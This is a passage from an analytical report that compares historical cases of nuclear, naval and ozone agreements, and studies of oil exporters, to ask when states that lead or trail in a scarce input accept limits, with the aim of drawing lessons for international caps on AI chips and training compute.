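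Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished their plan in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors alone could keep states honest, so they proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that any state seizing the plants on its own soil would reveal its intentions while the others still had time to react.

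Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the United States should give up its atomic monopoly because it would lose it anyway. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and thought international control would only speed this up. Sharing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. The United States would also be fairly safe during the transition, because its plants would stay on American soil and it would still be ahead if the plan broke down midway. A leading state gives up little by signing such an agreement if it expects to lose its advantage and can keep most of it until the new system works.

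President Truman then handed the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to a survey at the start, while the United States disarmed only in stages. Baruch inherited both ideas from Acheson's consultants, though critics have often blamed him for them. The consultants had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job and planned a transition by stages.

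The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* identifies one major change, in enforcement. Baruch demanded certain punishment for violators and wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing it in the UN Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe add that his plan left mining and refining to private companies.

Baruch's argument about the veto depended on time. In the speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. If it seized one of the authority's plants, it might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

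American officials disagreed about whether to press for enforcement. *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson in June 1946 that it was too early to raise enforcement at all. But a State Department document from that December still ruled out any veto that could obstruct the safeguards.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the veto was irrelevant because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war. More importantly for the question of inputs, he argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining assets, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch's plan asked it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have studied the survey and then left. For a state short of an input, its rival's uncertainty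 about the size of the shortage may be one of its few bargaining assets.

### The Soviet refusal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws. Verification would come later, and the veto would stay.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the resulting dispute as one about sequence. The United States wanted agreement on control before it reduced its arsenal, and the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations began. Baruch's sequence would have exposed Soviet secrets while the Americans still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans while nobody could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

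Soviet officials understood the freeze problem, that a limit on further development can lock in the position of whoever is ahead. In October 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin would not accept a plan that might have locked in the American position, even briefly.

The Soviet position on inspections was more flexible in public than in private. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between Stalin and Molotov, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the same time, a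 Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could have vetoed them in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

### How much the monopoly explains

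The veto dispute probably explains the least about why the Baruch Plan failed, although it dominated the public argument. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A concession on voting rules would hardly have changed Stalin's position.

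Mistrust explains more. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet spies in their atomic programme, though historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. Espionage also gave Stalin information that he might otherwise have had to bargain for. He even knew something about the uranium monopoly through Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington.

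The monopoly's effect is hard to separate from these other causes. It gave Stalin a strong reason to want a bomb and a good reason to reject any freeze before he had one. But Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to prevent an agreement. They think only very different circumstances could have produced one, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a balance between the two powers in both nuclear and conventional forces. If they are right about the balance, inequality was one of the obstacles, but removing it would have taken much more than sharing some ore.

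The effect of uranium is even harder to isolate, because the United States controlled both the ore and the finished weapon. A Soviet Union with plenty of uranium would still have faced an American nuclear monopoly in 1946. Control of the ore probably led American officials to predict that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb, and it gave them another secret to protect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that talks on international control risked revealing the trust's purchases.

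The American offer is also weaker evidence of the leading state's goodwill than it first appears. Acheson's consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but many officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, and most were not very worried about an arms race they expected to lead for years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

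### Warships, 1921 to 1936

The naval treaties are a more encouraging case, because the weaker side signed. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships. Money and shipyard capacity were the scarce inputs, and the United States had the most of both.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the largest class of warship. Fifteen of them were still under construction and would have totaled 618,000 tons, more than the 500,000 tons he proposed to keep. Japan would keep 300,000 tons and give up seven new ships totaling 289,000 tons. If both countries had finished these ships, Japan's fleet would have been 53% as large as the American one, compared with 60% under Hughes's proposal. Japan had planned eight more ships, but it could hardly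 afford them, and the United States could have built more in response.

The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as large as the defender's. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60%, 1.67 times. But American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes insisted on 60%.

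Japan accepted partly because the navy took up about a third of the government's budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, believed that Japan would lose a building race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including those in the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

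*The Purposes of Arms Control* cites this treaty as an example of two aims. The ratio favored Britain and the United States, while the limits on ships and bases were meant to make attack harder for everyone. The weaker side thus accepted unequal terms when they came with a concession it valued.

The American sacrifice was also smaller than it looked. Congress was reluctant to pay to finish the ships, so Hughes may have been giving up a fleet that existed mainly as a threat. A leader's advantage in capacity helps it in negotiations only if its rival believes the leader will pay to use that capacity, and in 1921 the Japanese government believed the United States would.

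### When a freeze helps the follower

The naval figures show that a freeze does not always favour the state that is ahead. Suppose the follower has a stock F and adds f to it each year, while the leader has L and adds l. After t years without a limit, the follower's stock as a share of the leader's is

(F + ft) / (L + lt)

This share rises if f/F is greater than l/L, and a freeze then stops the follower from catching up. If f/F is smaller, the freeze stops the follower from falling further behind. In 1921, the ships Japan was giving up would have added 96% to the tonnage it kept, while the ships the United States was giving up would have added 124%, so the freeze protected Japan's relative position. In 1946, the Soviet Union had no bombs, so any production would have narrowed the gap.

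### Why Japan left

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the naval treaties expired at the end of 1936. By then its naval officers saw less reason to accept the limits. Japan had built nearly up to its limits during the 1920s, while the United States had stayed below its own. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach the American limits. Building them would have pushed Japan back towards the ratio that many of its officers had always resented. The officers also hoped to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. The Yamato, which the navy began designing in 1934, displaced more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty limit for a battleship was 35,000.

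Japanese politics had also changed. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaties had gained control of naval policy. A government planning to expand in China would probably have resented the limits whatever it expected from a building race. Japanese officers also misjudged that race. The treaties had held back American industry more than Japanese industry, and in 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

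Coe and Vaynman argue instead that the treaties succeeded because governments could count each other's warships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear if anyone began a new one, and the French and Americans agreed. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but these hardly mattered. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have exposed how weak its defences were.

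This explains well why the powers limited battleships and not aircraft. It cannot explain why Japan signed in 1922 and left in the 1930s, since battleships were about as easy to count in both decades. The ability to check the limit made the treaty possible, but Japan's willingness to stay depended on something else.

### Material for bombs

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production for weapons. The United States had already stopped, and Russia, Britain and France announced their own halts over the next few years. The United States and Russia each held hundreds of tonnes left over from the Cold War, far more than they needed, so a ban on new production would have constrained them very little.

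Pakistan has a few tonnes of fissile material, less than India could draw on if it used plutonium from its civilian programme. Pakistan insists that a treaty must also deal with existing stocks. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, which would negotiate the treaty, agreed on a mandate that left this question open. The conference decides by consensus, and from 2009 Pakistan blocked the start of talks.

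Suppose the leader has 100 tonnes and the follower has five, and each produces half a tonne a year. The leader starts with 20 times as much, but after ten years it has 105 tonnes to the follower's ten, or about ten times as much. A ban on production today would keep the ratio at 20 to one for good. It would also look even-handed, because it applies the same rule to both states.

Pakistan's argument became stronger in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology made an exception to their rules for India. India could now import uranium for its civilian reactors and keep more of its own for weapons. But the exception also gives Pakistan a reason to want a ban, since India's lead might grow without one. Pakistan replies that India could still turn its existing plutonium into weapons after production stopped. Pakistan was also building new reactors to make plutonium, and its armed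 forces may simply have wanted more weapons.

Pakistan's refusal cannot explain all the delay, because little happened between 1995 and 2009 either. The United States caused some of that earlier delay. In 2004 the Bush administration said that it still supported a ban but no longer believed one could be verified effectively. It also said that the necessary inspections would compromise sensitive information. In 2006 it proposed a treaty without international verification, a position the Obama administration reversed in 2009. A leading state may support a freeze that preserves its stock and still refuse to let others verify it.

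States have tended to be more willing to ban the production of fissile material for weapons when they already had large stocks of it. President Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1956, when the United States had far more material than the Soviet Union, and Moscow refused. The Soviet Union proposed one in 1989, when its stocks were very large and American production reactors had shut down for safety reasons, and Washington refused. China, which has the least material of the five official nuclear powers except perhaps Britain, has never formally announced a halt to production.

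### Data from nuclear tests

Testing raises a similar problem, because a state that has tested many weapons keeps what it has learned. By 1996 the United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China about 45 each. India had carried out one and Pakistan none.

In 1958 Eisenhower's scientific advisers told him that a halt to nuclear testing would leave the United States technically ahead for some years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could largely monitor from outside the others' territory, but still allowed underground tests. France, which had first tested in 1960, and China,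 which was about to test its first bomb, refused to sign.

In 1996, negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. France and China each held a last series of tests before signing it. An expected limit gives states that are behind a reason to hurry, and a cap on AI training might do the same if negotiations took years.

India had called for an end to testing in 1954, but it refused to sign the test-ban treaty in 1996. It objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and that states with long test records could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. These arguments fit the freeze problem well. But India also objected to a clause that made its own ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect, which it saw as pressure on its sovereignty. Some of its officials also wanted to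 test. India exploded five more devices in May 1998 and then announced that it would stop testing.

The United States, which had the most nuclear test data, did not ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty either. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors would detect very small explosions and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. An administration can therefore negotiate a limit that preserves its country's lead and still fail to get it ratified. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify.

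### What the cases share

In most of these cases, the leader was willing to propose a limit, but on terms that protected much of its lead. Across its proposals, the United States would have kept a larger fleet than Japan's, its stocks of plutonium and uranium, the results of a thousand tests, and its bombs until international controls worked.

The followers' decisions varied more. They seem to have depended partly on whether the follower expected to catch up without a limit.

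| Proposed limit | Did the follower expect to gain ground without it? | Did checking require regular access to its territory? | Follower's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 (Soviet Union) | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Capital ships, 1921 (Japan) | No | No | Accepted |
| Capital ships, 1934 (Japan) | Its navy did | No | Left |
| Ban on new fissile material (Pakistan) | Probably | Yes | Blocked talks |
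| Full test ban, 1996 (India) | Yes | Rarely | Refused |

The difficulty of inspection might explain the Soviet and Pakistani refusals, but it does not explain Japan's withdrawal or India's refusal well. Expectations about catching up fit all five rows of the table, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the evidence for what a government expected comes partly from what it did.

China's decision to sign the test ban does not fit this explanation well. China had carried out about 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States, and the treaty locked in that difference. Its leaders may have decided that they had learned enough to deter an attack and didn't need to match the American record. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back, and that AI has no obvious plateau. If so, a state that is behind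 in AI may be less willing to accept limits that keep it there.

A freeze on the number of AI chips might suit China better than its reputation as the follower suggests. Huawei's expected output is even further behind Nvidia's than China's existing stock of compute is behind America's. If Chinese companies could buy no foreign chips, a freeze would stop China from falling further behind, as the Washington treaty did for Japan. But the Chinese government would see this benefit only if it accepts these forecasts. If it expects its own factories to improve quickly, it has the same reason to refuse that Stalin had.

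### How far a few cases can be trusted

Each outcome has more possible causes than there are cases to test them on. The country that led in uranium also led in bombs, Japan's naval decisions changed along with its foreign policy, and Pakistan's views on fissile material can't be separated from its rivalry with India. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how officials reasoned at each step instead of drawing conclusions from the final result. That is easier for the United States than for the Soviet Union, whose records are much thinner.

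Chips have many civilian uses, whereas uranium in 1945 had few and battleships had none. The leader might therefore be less willing to make an offer like the one of 1946, and the follower would have commercial as well as military reasons to build its own supply.

These cases also cannot show how often an advantage prevents negotiations from starting. Historians write about these negotiations because somebody proposed a limit and left documents behind. A state with a secure monopoly might see no need to propose anything, and there would then be no plan or refusal to study.

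## Historical cases: access to an input in return for restraint

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States tried to keep its nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law stopped officials from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Secrecy did not hold other countries back for long. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and both would soon have reactors to offer other countries. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to share nuclear technology instead. Under his proposal, governments would give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The programme that followed was called Atoms for Peace, after the speech.

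### Reactors in return for a promise

Congress rewrote the law in 1954. Under Section 123 of the new act, a country could receive American reactors and nuclear material once it had signed a cooperation agreement and promised to use them peacefully. The United States now has 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed, opened in 1957. It never distributed much uranium, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with buyers. Its main job became safeguards, the accounting and inspections that help show whether a country has moved civilian nuclear material into a weapons programme.

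The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these separate deals into a general one. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under Article III, exporters may supply such states only if safeguards apply. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under the same article, parties that can help commit to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article doesn't mention enrichment or set any quantity, price or date. Buyers and suppliers have argued ever since about whether the right to nuclear energy includes making nuclear fuel.

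The suppliers gained export orders, influence over foreign energy programmes and inspectors inside them. The buyers gave up the option of building a bomb and some control over their own reactors. Under current US law, a buyer needs American consent before it enriches uranium supplied under its agreement or reprocesses the used fuel to extract plutonium. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

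In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about 40 could build them, according to a count cited in *The IAEA Solution*. Stafford and Trager partly credit civilian nuclear assistance, which they say helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. But West Germany and Japan also had American protection. Many of the other signatories never wanted a bomb, so their promises are weak evidence that civilian assistance can secure restraint.

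### The American hold on enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need between 3% and 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Until the early 1970s, American government plants did almost all the enrichment for reactors outside the communist countries. American companies also sold the reactor type that needed enriched fuel. A country that bought one and then broke its promise could lose its fuel supply and be left with an expensive reactor it couldn't run.

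The United States weakened this hold itself. Orders had exceeded the capacity of its plants, and in mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts. The government wanted private companies to build the next plant, and none did. The government still kept some fuel for diplomacy. *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*, a report by the congressional audit office GAO, describes provisional contracts signed that June for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, to honour recent presidential promises.

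The United States assured other customers that it would meet their future needs. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* noted that they would have preferred contracts. The group warned that the gap between assurances and contracts was pushing buyers to find other suppliers or start their own enrichment programmes, and it counted American enrichment services among the tools of nonproliferation policy. In an internal paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), officials complained that customers were now buying reactors as well as fuel elsewhere, and that the United States had "contrived to bring our nuclear competitors into existence".

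That last claim goes too far, because other suppliers had begun to emerge before the American order books closed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, through the company that became Urenco. The Soviet Union signed its first contract with a Western customer in 1971, and France founded a rival consortium, Eurodif, in 1973. European governments already wanted their own supply, and the American shortage then helped them find customers.

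By the time the US government took new orders again, it had to offer better terms. Its older contract had committed customers for ten years and left them with most of the risk. An official later told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that in the summer of 1978 the government began offering a rolling five-year contract that shared the risk.

An unreliable supplier loses leverage in the same way as one with competitors. Suppose that American fuel is worth 10 a year to a buyer, that fuel from a supplier who asks for no promise is worth 4, and that the freedom to enrich is worth 5. The buyer agrees not to enrich in return for the American fuel, since 10 is more than 4 plus 5. If the other supplier improves its offer to 7, the buyer refuses the American condition. It also refuses if the other offer stays at 4 but it sees only an 80% chance that the American fuel will arrive, because that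 fuel is then worth 8 to it and the alternative is still worth 9.

The new suppliers also spread the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in 1975, and Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no inspector had the right to check. The Indian government said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful, of a kind engineers might use for mining or digging canals. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India.

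India's 1974 nuclear test showed exporters that a loosely worded promise of peaceful use could leave a buyer room to build a nuclear explosive, but competition was making it harder for any one exporter to insist on stricter terms. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants, and France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. That year seven exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. In 1978 they published common guidelines, under which they would require safeguards on a list of exports and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The members became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

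In the example above, common rules restore the leverage that suppliers lose by competing. If every supplier demands the same promise, a buyer that keeps its freedom to enrich gets no foreign fuel and has a payoff of 5. The buyer would accept the condition even if it thought the supplier only 60% likely to deliver, since a 60% chance of the fuel is worth 6.

South Korea gave up its planned reprocessing plant in January 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold support for its next power reactor. France dropped its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978. The threat to South Korea's nuclear supply may not have been enough by itself, because the country also depended on American troops, and American officials hinted that the alliance was at risk too. Pakistan had less to lose, and by 1978 it was already working on centrifuges, which offered another route to weapons material.

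The supplier of India's Tarapur nuclear power station changed its conditions after the sale. In 1963 the United States promised to fuel the station for 30 years, but a 1978 US law required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused. In 1982 France took over the fuel supply, with American consent and with safeguards on Tarapur alone. India lost little by keeping its other facilities closed to inspectors.

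The group tightened its rules slowly. It did not make safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities a general condition of supply until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 2011 it added that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must normally have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that lets IAEA inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy organisation, notes that the guidelines are not binding. The United States strongly supported the group's 2008 exception for India, and American officials said it would lead to reactor sales, but no US company has sold India a reactor since.

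### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest version of the bargain. American and Emirati officials signed a first agreement in January 2009, but members of Congress objected that it did not firmly rule out enrichment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the two governments signed a new version in May, and it took effect in December. The new version added an article that bans enrichment and reprocessing on Emirati territory. If the UAE breaks this commitment, the United States can end cooperation and demand its materials and technology back. An official explained in *Senate Hearing 111-331* that American companies could not export nuclear technology to the UAE until it had brought the Additional Protocol into force.

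In return, the Emirates expected long-term fuel supply from abroad, according to the UAE Embassy, along with the political benefits of being a model customer. They had no enrichment programme to close, so they gave up little at the time by making the promise. A South Korean consortium won the contract for their four reactors that December, but its design used American technology, so the deal still depended on the agreement with Washington. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association pointed out that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France, but that would have mattered more if the Emirates had wanted to enrich.

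Saudi Arabia wanted to be able to enrich uranium. It talked with Washington about nuclear cooperation for more than a decade but refused to meet two US conditions, that it renounce enrichment and that it accept the Additional Protocol. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. In 2023 the Saudi energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the entire fuel cycle. The Trump administration eventually dropped both conditions, and the two governments announced a 30-year agreement on 22 July 2026.

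| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Enrichment level | None | Up to 5% at first, and up to 20% after another study |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Anywhere the protocol allows | Only at sites used for cooperation with the United States |

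IAEA inspectors could visit the covered Saudi sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and ordinary treaty safeguards would apply to the rest of the programme. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. But the extra access covers the sites where Americans would work, and a secret programme would probably be elsewhere.

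The administration's main argument is that Saudi Arabia could have turned to other suppliers. *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that the kingdom has long said it could turn to China or Russia. It had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would have supplied enrichment technology. Neither had done so despite working with the kingdom for years, and Russia earns more when it can sell fuel for the life of a reactor. Saudi Arabia therefore had several possible suppliers of reactors but perhaps none of enrichment technology, which it wanted most.

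The number of suppliers therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two agreements, since the Emirates also had several to choose from in 2009. Saudi Arabia valued enrichment more than the Emirates did, largely because of Iran, and it could wait. The American administration also wanted the contracts. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) describes the American gains as commercial opportunities and more influence over the Saudi programme. Buyers needed American enrichment in the 1970s, but by 2026 the United States had so little civilian enrichment capacity that it struggled to meet its own needs, and it was considering whether to build a plant for a customer.

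As of 3 December 2026, the agreement was not yet in force. The Senate expected to vote within days on a resolution to block it, but the resolution was unlikely to succeed in stopping it. The congressional review was due to end in mid-December. Democrats, who had won both chambers in November, could still restrict nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia from January. President Trump had also said that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition.

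The Saudi terms may undo some of the restraint that earlier agreements secured, because a supplier that relaxes its terms for one important buyer may have to relax them for others. The Emirates' agreement lets them ask for new terms if another state in the region gets better ones. Iran has long objected to limits that its neighbours don't face, and the United States wants it to stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years. South Korea has also been negotiating over enrichment since Washington dropped its opposition in November 2025, though without American technology.

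### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, combined access and restraint more successfully. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The protocol required industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1999. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

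DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed limits for years. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop production. It expected regulation in any case, and a worldwide limit would bind its competitors too. A limit would also make CFCs scarce and so create a market for more expensive substitutes, which large chemical companies were best placed to develop. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and had to start again, though European producers suspected that the Americans already had some ready. The limit gave companies like DuPont a new source of profit to replace the old one, whereas a cap on AI training offers chip companies no obvious replacement for lost sales.

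The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties and later stop selling to them, and they restricted imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods to member countries, joined in 1992. The trade restrictions worked because most large markets were already in the treaty. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits could be exempted, which made the restrictions easier to defend as a way to protect the ozone layer.

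Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India, which had large populations and few refrigerators, to join the Montreal Protocol. Poorer countries already had ten extra years to comply, but the two governments also wanted money and technology. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Its initial three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. The recipients could therefore block conditions they disliked, which no buyer of American reactor fuel could do.

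Compliance has been good but not perfect. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and Russia kept producing them for several years after its deadline. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that someone was making one of the banned chemicals again. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The scientists detected the violation without inspecting any factories, although finding its source took longer.

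The Montreal Protocol was an easier case than arms control for two reasons. The United States expected to benefit from less skin cancer even if few other countries took part, and a country that cheated gained some cheap coolant, which did not threaten its neighbours' survival.

### When access bought restraint

Having few suppliers helped, but their willingness to impose the same terms seems to have mattered more than their number. France, the alternative supplier to both South Korea and India, gave up the reprocessing sale to South Korea but supplied fuel for India's Tarapur plant without the condition Washington had wanted. For advanced chips, the other governments in the supply chain would have to hold to common terms, and China's own factories would be the competitor outside the group.

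The promise also had to be specific and open to inspection, and India's was neither. Iraq had signed the treaty and admitted inspectors, but they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, so they largely missed its secret programme in the 1980s. A supplier can monitor what it delivers fairly easily, but it has much more difficulty finding what the buyer builds alone. The Saudi agreement may have the same weakness.

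Supply also had to continue, and the buyer had to expect it to. Iran bought into Eurodif in the 1970s and lent money for its plant, but after the revolution of 1979 it fell out with its partners and never received the enriched uranium it had expected. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. Ukraine's agreement of January 1994 with Russia and the United States handled the problem better at first. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine was to send Russia at least 200 warheads, so each side could stop if the other did. But once the last warheads had left in 1996, Ukraine had nothing comparable to hold back, and in 2014 Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that can no longer resume the race faces the same danger.

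Finally, the type of input mattered. India's research reactor produced plutonium that was well suited to a bomb, while fuel for a power reactor is much safer to sell. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming that plants leave 0.3% uranium-235 in their waste, uranium enriched to 5% has already had about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and uranium at 20% has had about nine-tenths. Selling fuel is still fairly safe if the buyer has no enrichment plant to do the rest.

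Chips are harder than reactor fuel to trade for restraint. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a buyer keeps its chips. The buyer can also train a dangerous model on them directly, whereas making a weapon from reactor fuel takes a further step such as more enrichment. Rented computing power is more like fuel, but a buyer that remembers 1974 might not want to depend on it.

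## Statistics and experiments on rents, dependence and restraint

The last two sections covered about a dozen negotiations, each with its own causes. Researchers need many more countries to test whether owning a scarce input generally makes a state less willing to accept binding limits. They can study oil exporters, because dozens of states sell oil that the rest of the world needs, and each has had to decide over the decades which treaties to join.

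### Oil exports and binding commitments

In *Oil and International Cooperation*, Ross and Voeten study 176 countries from 1970 to the mid-2000s. They measure a country's dependence on oil by the share of oil and gas in its exports. They count the international organisations each country belongs to, separating those that require almost nothing of their members from "costly" ones that can bind or pressure them. They also use an index from 0 to 100 of how far a country accepts the authority of international courts and tribunals. They follow each country over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as geography, do not affect the result.

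The estimates imply that a country that went from exporting no oil to exporting only oil would belong to 0.9 fewer demanding organisations and score 7.3 points lower on the index. Its membership of the undemanding organisations would hardly change. Oil exporters thus seem to avoid binding commitments but not international bodies in general.

The effect on membership is small relative to the average country's membership of about 31 costly organisations. The effect on the index is larger relative to the average score of 27. Ross and Voeten stress that being a major oil exporter matters more than twice as much as being a democracy, which scholars usually treat as an important cause of cooperation. But democracy adds only about a third of an organisation in the same estimates.

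Their explanation is that most governments accept outside rules to attract foreign investors and gain access to foreign markets, but oil exporters get both without doing so. Sudan was under sanctions and fighting an insurgency in the 2000s, yet state-owned companies from China, India and Malaysia invested enough to help it triple its oil production.

Some investment treaties send disputes to the World Bank's arbitration body, which a host government can't control. In a sample of 1,031 treaties, the odds of a stronger arbitration clause were about a third lower if the host exported only oil than if it exported none. Oil exporters were about as willing as other states to sign such clauses when they were the investors' home country, so that arbitration would mostly constrain the other government. A state with most of the world's chips might likewise favour strict inspections of its rival and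 resist them at home.

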